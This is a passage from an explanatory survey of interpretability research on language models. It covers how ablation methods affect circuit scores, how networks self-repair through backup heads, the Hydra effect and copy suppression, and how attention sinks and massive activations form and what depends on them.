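Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes the same kind of sentence. The circuit's score is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The researchers who described the circuit reported a score of 87%, which they got by replacing whole components with averages, and only at particular token positions.

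Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score. Resampling lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher result than averaging first. The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit gave the right name a stronger advantage than the full model did.

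Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Both answers are valid because the choice of ablation helps define the task by determining what information the circuit is given.

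Later evidence suggests that the choice of ablation method matters less when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Li and Subramani ablated circuits in five models on six tasks, and the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit, which is usually most of the model. A high correlation shows only that the effects rank similarly under the two methods, and their sizes could still differ.

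### Collapse onto another behaviour

When removing components lowers a network's accuracy, the drop alone does not show what the network does instead. Khemais considers a network that handles two kinds of input by two different rules, with an internal score that selects the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 5 for the first kind and −3 for the second, and that a set of components contributes 4 to the first score and −4 to the second. Removing them leaves a score of 1 in both cases. The network then applies the first rule to everything, so it stays correct on the first kind of input and makes one predictable kind of error on the second.

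Khemais looked for this in small transformers trained to look up values in a list of key–value pairs. A marker showed whether the next token was the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. The ablation was a low-rank edit, which removes a few directions from a component's weights and leaves the rest working.

In one network, ablating a single attention head this way made the network decode keys that were not coded. It gave the exact answer this mistake would produce on 93% of uncoded inputs, and still answered 96% of coded inputs correctly. Ablating the same head together with the feed-forward block in its layer replaced this error with the opposite one. The network took coded keys at face value 98% of the time and answered almost all uncoded inputs correctly.

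The simple theory rules out such a reversal when its conditions hold, so at least one of the ablations must have violated them. Khemais's measurements suggest that the joint ablation did, because the contributions it removed did not balance between the two kinds of input. Across all the ablations tested, an approximate version of the conditions guaranteed collapse for only 10% of input pairs, but collapse occurred in 44.5%. So the theory is better at explaining this kind of failure than at predicting when it will happen.

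*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a language model responds to prompts whose worked examples add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 makes 3. Ablating the attention heads responsible for the extra one reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary, correct answers to 100%. The heads are therefore necessary for off-by-one addition but not for ordinary addition.

### What a sound claim needs

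Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so the natural comparison is a random set of the same size. The types of component should match too. In one Llama model, feed-forward blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and a random set would contain far fewer of them. Li and Subramani therefore draw the same number of each type from outside the circuit and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

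By this measure, their circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks were clearly necessary for five of the six tasks but barely necessary for the sixth, evaluating logical expressions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets.

Researchers can make the test stricter by comparing a task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks. When Li and Subramani used integrated gradients to find circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. For circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components common to all six tasks' circuits include a head that attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text.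 Ablating a component may therefore reduce accuracy on addition only because the model needs that component for every task.

Testing several substitutes shows whether a result depends on which one is used. The off-by-one result held under zero ablation, mean ablation and an ablation tailored to each prompt. The result for massive activations did depend on the substitute, since only zeroing them did harm.

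Researchers need to ablate components jointly because ablating them one at a time can miss a component whose work others can take over, and can make each half of a cancelling pair look essential. The number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each added component, so testing them all is feasible only for small sets. Khemais tested all 39 combinations of the selected components across five networks. A rule for when the theory would work, drawn from the first 14 combinations, seemed clean but failed for nine of the 39.

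The last control is to repeat the experiment with several seeds. Yao and colleagues used ten seeds for one size of Pythia. Khemais's five networks learned the same kind of task, but only one collapsed strongly in both directions. Two collapsed strongly in one direction, and two collapsed only partially in either.

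## Why does removing an important component sometimes change so little?

A network sometimes keeps its performance on a task after researchers remove the components that normally carry the task out. In self-repair, a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components' contributions shift within the same run, as later layers respond to the altered residual stream.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

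In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend from the last word to "Mary" and directly raise its score. Before the model converted scores to probabilities, the right name's score was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

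Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now raised the right name's score. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the wrong name.

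Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how much the backups matter. On their sentences, ablating the three name movers changed the lead by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of ablating them separately. When they removed the name movers but held the likely backups at their usual outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond, the lead dropped sharply.

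OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero at each training step. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout made the model robust to missing parts. If so, training selected the backup components for roughly the role they play when another component is removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-weight member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change as a result. They ablated a layer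 by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also deprive later layers of information. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, the heads in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

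The late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The feed-forward share grew with depth. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the ablated network differed from the intact one. Nearly all of that compensation came from feed-forward blocks lowering the score less, and few new heads became more important.

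McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. Without dropout, no training step deliberately disabled a layer, so training did not explicitly reward compensating for a missing one. They conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break components by itself, which would favour robust networks.

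### Copy suppression

An attention head can oppose a prediction for reasons unrelated to repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had found lowering the right name's score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". Removing everything the head does except this copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

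Copy suppression lowers the intact model's loss and also produces self-repair. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers the suppression of "Mary", so ablating the name movers weakens the suppression. Head 10.7 and the similar head 11.10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in these sentences.

The backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed. Their attention to the name raises its score, whereas attention from head 10.7 lowers it.

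McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. They don't know why copy suppression forms. One of their theories is that early heads learn to copy words too readily and later heads form to correct them. In that case, self-repair would be a by-product of a correction that was useful for other reasons.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

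Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside narrow tasks. They ablated each head in pythia-1b separately on a million tokens of its training text, then ran similar tests on other models. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

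Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's whole contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One cause they identified is the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

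change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, without any other head or neuron responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. In one small Pythia model, zeroing a last-layer head that had been helping could even raise the correct token's score.

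They also found neurons that partly erase what an earlier head writes, as six heads did in the four-layer model described earlier. If the head adds x to a score and the neurons respond by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.3x. A few neurons often did much of the erasing, though which ones depended on the text. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final block's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

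Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest a broader reason for self-repair. The residual stream may hold a draft of the answer, and many layers may correct whatever errors remain in it. If a head that normally does a task is missing, the task is still undone when a later head reads the stream, so that head may do it. As evidence, they note that GPT-2's backup heads move names on some ordinary text, and that they start doing so in the sentences about Mary and John when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have any backup.

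### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, preprint, October 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. It proposes that later parts of the intact network already oppose the component in proportion to its signal. Ablation removes the signal, and the opposition stops, so the later parts appear to compensate.

An ordinary ablation experiment compares only the intact and ablated states, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on when a component fails from one that responds gradually to the component's signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps.

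Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, the verdict depended heavily on a core of one or two neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the paired statement cut the correct verdict's lead over the incorrect one by 53 to 57%.

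The dose λ is the share of the core's normal true-or-false signal that remains. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4.

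| Neuron set to | Dose λ | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | The normal signal |
| 5 | 0.5 | Half the signal |
| 4 | 0 | No signal either way |
| 2 | −1 | The partner's signal |
| 0 | −2 | A reversed signal, twice the normal strength |

In this example, zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the network towards the wrong verdict, more strongly than the false statement would. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair and can be extreme when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference.

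At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of later directions, such as the fixed direction in which a neuron writes to the residual stream. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the opposite dose, and recorded how much of the right verdict's lead disappeared. For doses between −1 and 1, the results were close to a straight line:

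E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal is withdrawn. If γ is positive, it is a relay, and its contribution falls. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma rose from −2.1 in the intact model, where it worked against the right verdict, to +3.9 as the core's signal was reduced and then reversed.

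The same law can describe a backup that seems idle in the intact network because its own support for the answer exactly cancels the core's influence on it. With own = 1 and γ = −1, the backup's contribution is 0 in the intact network, 1 when the core carries no signal, and 2 when the core's signal is reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights for directions that raise or lower the scores of words about truth or falsehood, and tested those. The core could influence 81 of them. In their preprint, they report that 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

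They then tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, with two of GPT-2 small's three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup heads. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the three heads that didn't follow the law, two barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled head 10.7.

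### One cause or several?

The dose account brings several earlier findings under one rule. In copy suppression and in the erasing neurons, components oppose a target and do so less when it disappears. The account may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because an ordinary ablation gives each text a different dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives GPT-2's name movers. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of sentence pairs for one head and 8% for another. But they did not test this explanation of the noise on ordinary text, where most passages have no matched partner from which to calculate a dose.

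LayerNorm's rescaling is a separate cause. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than the roughly 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, but the two figures measure different things and come from different interventions. Deleting a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a similar statement doesn't necessarily do so. Responses can also follow the same law for different reasons. Head 10.7 and the backup heads all offset the loss of the name movers, but head 10.7 does so by lowering a name's score less, and the backup heads by raising it more.

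The count of 68 directions overstates the evidence for a straight line. A direction was counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, which can also be true of a curve or a switch. The predictions at intermediate doses are a better test, but many smooth curves would pass it too. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so if a part switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look gradual.

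The GPT-2 result has a further weakness. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurement taken on the intact model, two of the seven heads no longer qualified. One head that did qualify is in a layer before the name movers, so they can't affect it.

The responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1, so the law doesn't predict the result of an ablation that falls outside it, such as the zero ablation in the example above. The true-or-false experiments cover only one task, with the answer read from a single token. The proportion of counterweights to relays may also reflect the choice to study directions with recognizable words about truth.

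The weights provide some independent support for the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation. In all four models, directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, this measure can't distinguish counterweights from relays. The preprint makes a good case that much of what looks like a response to damage is ordinary opposition, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way.

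If this explanation is right, there is less need to explain why training would prepare a network for damage that never occurs, and more need to explain why later parts oppose earlier ones. Copy suppression may be one reason, since it lowers the intact network's loss. However, the dose experiments examined only finished models, so they don't show how the couplings formed.

### What a null result can show

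Because of self-repair, removing a component can have no effect even when it contributes to the answer. Suppose the right answer's score is the sum of three parts' outputs. Part A adds 2. Part B adds 2 minus A's output, so it normally adds 0. Part C always adds 0. If A is removed, B adds 2 and the score stays at 2, just as it does when C is removed.

| Removed | A writes | B writes | C writes | Score |
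|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| A and C | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one part leaves the score at 2. Someone who ran only these three tests would conclude that all three parts are idle, even though A supplies the whole score and B can replace it. Only removing A and B together shows that the network needs at least one of them. The opposite happens in the earlier toy model, where removing either of the cancelling numbers does harm, although removing both does none.

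Compensation in real networks is usually partial. If B made up for only 70% of the loss, as in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, removing A would lower the score from 2 to 1.4. That drop would show that A matters but understate its contribution. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is a limited problem for researchers looking for circuits, because a few components are much more important than the rest and usually stand out even when ablation underestimates them. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, and on narrow tasks self-repair can be complete.

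Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based only on these measurements can tell them apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, instead compares a part's ablation effect before and after the main components are removed. In the example, removing A raises B's ablation effect from 0 to 2 but leaves C's at 0.

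In GPT-2 small, this method ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. It placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. A control experiment tested whether any similar damage would work as well by removing other sets of three heads that did about as much harm. The backups then ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

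Conditional co-ablation also avoids testing every combination of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, but the computation the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of candidate heads. However, researchers have to know which main components to remove first. In this case, earlier work had already identified the name movers.

If removing a part changes nothing, the network can do without that part on the data tested, as long as everything else stays in place. By definition, the part then has a load of 0, but its load can rise if another part is lost. In the example, A has a load of 0 while B is present and 2 once B is gone, much as one copy of a duplicated gene becomes necessary after the other stops working.

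## How do attention sinks and massive activations arise, and what depends on them?

Part A in that example supplies the whole answer, yet the network appears not to depend on it. A network can also depend heavily on a component that carries almost no information about the text. Attention sinks and massive activations are the best-studied cases. An attention sink is a token with little content, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention. Massive activations are huge, nearly constant values in the residual stream, and LLaMA2 cannot function without them. The two usually occur on the same tokens, and in many finished models the massive activations produce the sinks.

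### Attention has to go somewhere

An attention head gives every position j that it can see a score s(j), then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on j = exp(s(j)) / sum of exp(s(k)) over all visible positions k.

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. Suppose a head links objects to their verbs, and the text so far contains no verb. If 1,000 earlier tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average over all of them to the residual stream, which is noise for the head's task.

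If one more token scores 10 whatever the text is about, it takes 96% of the attention, because exp(10) is about 22,000. If its value vector (the information that the head copies from it) is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 4% of what it was. When a verb does appear and scores 14, it takes 98% of the attention and the head works normally. The sink's score is in effect a threshold that other tokens' scores must exceed.

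Real heads resemble this sketch. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the scores of the sink tokens are slightly positive. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has much smaller value vectors than other tokens. Its keys, the vectors that a head compares with a query from the current position, are also much smaller, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, which is enough to give the first token a high score.

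Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention, averaged over a text of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink. The figure is still 91% when randomly chosen tokens replace real text, so the sinks depend little on the text's meaning. Sinks appear even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

### Why the first token serves

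A head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones, so the first token is the only one that can serve as a sink for every position.

The first token also has only itself to attend to. Attention in the early layers therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, whereas the result at any other position depends on the tokens before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that this map turns almost any first token towards one direction, which a feed-forward block then amplifies. They placed each token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text, and at least 98% of the tokens in every model developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations at other positions.

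Periods and newlines can become sinks in a similar way. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, so the model processes them much like a first token. Sun and colleagues, who described massive activations in 2024, suggest that these tokens also become sinks because they have little meaning of their own, so a model loses little by overwriting them.

Whether sinks form, and where, depends on the input and the model. When a text repeats a single token, every position in a LLaMA model has the same residual stream. All positions then have massive activations, attention spreads out among them, and Gu and colleagues found no sinks. When they trained models with the first five tokens as a prefix, sinks appeared among those five tokens, not only on the first. In image transformers, where every patch can attend to every other, Sun and colleagues found massive activations on different patches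 in different images.

### How a huge value becomes a constant

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and its massive activations first appear after the feed-forward block in layer 2. For the few coordinates of the residual stream that become massive, this block behaves roughly like

output = λ (s · h)²,

where h is the token's normalized stream, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token that lines up with s twice as well gets four times the output. Most tokens barely line up with s, but a first token does, and two of its coordinates jump to averages of about 2,557 and −1,507. The typical size of an entry is 0.2.

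Each later layer adds values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the two entries barely change until layer 31, where another feed-forward block cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The early and late blocks form a cancelling pair like a and b in the toy model, except that the layers in between use the large values.

Those layers receive a normalized copy of the stream. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides a list by its root mean square (RMS) and then applies learned scale factors. Suppose a list of 4,096 entries contains the two values above and the remaining entries are each 0.4 in size. The RMS is about 46. Before the scale factors are applied, dividing by the RMS turns the two large entries into 55 and −33 and shrinks the rest to 0.009. The result contains almost no information about the word at that position, so each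 head receives nearly the same vector from the sink token in every text and computes nearly the same key from it. Consistent with this, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that sinks begin in the layer immediately after the one that creates the massive activations.

In the forward pass, making the two large entries larger barely changes the normalized output. Doubling both also doubles the RMS, so their normalized values stay at 55 and −33, while the rest shrink only from 0.009 to 0.004.

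Training also sends gradients backwards through the same division, and there the size matters a great deal. If a list is a hundred times longer, a small change to one of its entries changes the normalized result by only a hundredth as much. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, state this as a bound:

gradient before normalization ≤ (largest scale factor × gradient after normalization) / RMS.

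With an RMS of 46 instead of 0.4, the bound is more than a hundred times tighter.

### What fails without them

Zeroing the two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B raises the loss by about 7.1 nats, but setting them to their average values does no harm, as with the constant offset in the toy model. Sun and colleagues found similar results on web text, books and Wikipedia articles. The largest activation in this model hardly varies from text to text, with a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6.

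Normalization explains why setting the massive activations to zero does so much damage. In the list of 4,096 entries, zeroing the two large values lowers the RMS from 46 to 0.4, so normalization scales each remaining entry to 1 instead of 0.009. The later heads then receive an amplified representation of the first word instead of a constant vector.

Not every model depends on its massive activations this much. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models, this time with the usual marker at the start of the text. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia articles, with the load in nats calculated from them:

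| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average | Load under zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 7.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 0.01 |

By the usual definition, a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. All seven models have massive activations, but they depend on only some of them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which ones a model needs. Zeroing them tended to do more harm where the values rise abruptly in the first layers, stay flat and fall abruptly at the end, although Gemma-7B is an exception.

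Mistral's perplexity of 26 million after zeroing is also far worse than the 32,000 it would have if it gave each of its 32,000 tokens the same probability. The damaged network must be giving the actual next token much less probability than a uniform guess would, so part of the load comes from spoofing.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* shows that attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start-of-text token. The token's residual stream then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' streams. In the layers where sinks are common, this token is normally a sink in 85 to 100% of the heads, but after the ablation it was a sink in none.

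The ablation also removed what they call compression, the concentration of the residual streams in a single direction. They measure it by stacking the residual streams of all tokens into a table, with one row per token, and calculating how much of the table's total squared size lies in one direction. In the middle layers of the intact model, nearly all of it does, and the entropy of the distribution over directions falls to 0.02 bits. After the ablation, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits. In other models, such as Pythia-410m, massive activations build up in several stages, and compression disappeared only when every stage was ablated.

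Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one huge row is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction then holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token has a row of length 100 and 100 other tokens have rows of length 1, that share is at least 10,000/10,100, or about 99%. Massive activations clearly cause the low entropy, but because the bound holds however varied the other rows are, the low entropy is weak evidence that the model has condensed what it represents about the text.

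A network can need massive activations without needing them at full strength. Shi and colleagues weakened their influence in Qwen3-4B by masking some coordinates of the input to attention, which partly reduced the sinks. With this masking and no retraining, a fine-tuned copy of the model scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher on five tests. The gains are small, but zeroing massive activations can halve a model's accuracy.

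### When they appear in training

Sinks form early in training. When Gu and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with about 60 million weights for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then became more pronounced. They appeared later and stayed weaker when the learning rate was lower, and they disappeared when the model had too little training text and began to memorize it. In Pythia-410m and Pythia-6.9b, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations, sinks and compression emerge together around step 1,000 of 143,000, at about the same time as Pythia models learn verb agreement. These models therefore learn most of what they know after the sinks have formed.

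Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token have indices 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no overlap. The number of massive coordinates, the layer where they arise and the position of the sink can also differ between seeds.

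The top three coordinates are fixed early. In the default version, they had taken the first three ranks by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, and they kept them to the end. The dependence on them kept changing long after that. At step 16,000, ablating any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by between 0.004 and 0.015. Ablating all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects, so each could partly compensate for the loss of the others. Over the rest of training, the top three's share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% to 99% as the other coordinates shrank, and one that had long ranked fourth collapsed. McClendon and colleagues tested several explanations of why some coordinates survive and others don't, but the results supported none of them.

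Weight decay limits how large the winners become. McClendon and colleagues describe the rise of a massive activation as a contest between training updates that enlarge it and weight decay that shrinks it. In simplified form, for an activation of size m,

dm/dt = c/m − λm,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and c sets the strength of the updates. The first term gets weaker as m grows. While m is small, decay hardly matters and m grows with the square root of time. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at

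m = √(c/λ).

The peak size should therefore scale as λ^(−1/2), so that four times as much weight decay halves it. In small models trained with different values of λ, the measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57. This match is limited support for the prediction, because the form c/m was chosen to fit these peaks. The growth of the weights that write the massive activation is better support. Their overall size grew with the square root of time before the peak, as predicted. With no weight decay, the activation had not peaked by the end of the run.

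The equation doesn't cover what happens after the peak. At ordinary weight decay, the activation then shrank while the weights that write it kept growing, and McClendon and colleagues leave the reason open.

Much larger models show a similar effect of weight decay. In the 7-billion-weight models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the share of heads with sinks from 46% to 34%. Doubling the training text lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the share of heads with sinks to 63%. Once an activation is big enough to dominate the normalized list, making it bigger does little to strengthen the sink.

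Training also restores massive activations. McClendon and colleagues took a model with 51 million weights, zeroed the weights that write its largest activation, and resumed training. The activation grew back within a few hundred steps. When they doubled those weights instead, training shrank the activation again. In further tests, training removed almost the same share of the excess when they enlarged one coordinate of the sink token (73%) as when they enlarged sixteen together (71%), which suggests that it was correcting the token's total size. The regrowth is evidence that the trained model was using the large activation. Its other weights had already adjusted to a large sink token, so restoring the token's size helped, regardless of what first made it large.

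### Why heads have sinks

The rival explanations of sinks and massive activations partly answer different questions, such as why heads attend to a sink at all, why the sink token's activation vector is so large, and why a few coordinates account for so much of that size.

According to the softmax account, attention sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with sigmoid attention, which weights each token independently and doesn't constrain the total. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. Because they changed the attention function before training, the result is evidence about how sinks arise.

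Softmax is not sufficient for sinks, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model that kept softmax but gave each head a gate, a multiplier computed from the current token's residual stream that can reduce the head's output. The share of heads with sinks dropped from 46% to 6%, but only to 41% when the gates were the same for every input. So sinks seem to substitute for a gate that depends on the input. If so, the sink is not a by-product, because letting a head add nothing when it has nothing useful to add would have lowered the loss from the start.

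Another proposal is that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer of attention blends information from different positions, and after many layers the tokens' representations could become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues (2025), as summarized by McClendon and colleagues, argue that attending to the first token limits this blending, particularly in long texts. Consistent with this proposal, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in trained networks, the spread of heads' attention drops sharply in the layers where massive activations emerge. This shows what sinks do after training, but the result would look the same if they had formed for another reason.

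A training experiment counts against over-mixing as the main cause. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the loss only at positions with at least about 1,000 tokens before them, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13% or less. If sinks were mainly a safeguard against over-mixing in long texts, they should have remained common. The researchers conclude that sinks mostly help heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones don't help. The experiment doesn't exclude a smaller role for over-mixing, because it changed which predictions counted toward the loss, not how much mixing occurs in a given text.

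### Why a few coordinates carry the size

A transformer's design doesn't single out any coordinate of the residual stream. One could rotate the stream's axes, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get almost the same network. A sink token's vector could therefore be just as long with its length spread over a thousand coordinates.

The optimizer probably causes the alignment with the axes. Most language models learn with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Because Adam does this weight by weight, it treats the existing axes differently from any rotated set. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as the cause of the alignment and traced it to Adam's weight-by-weight scaling. McClendon and colleagues also cite a model with 1.4 billion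 weights that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimizer, and that model lacked the usual outliers.

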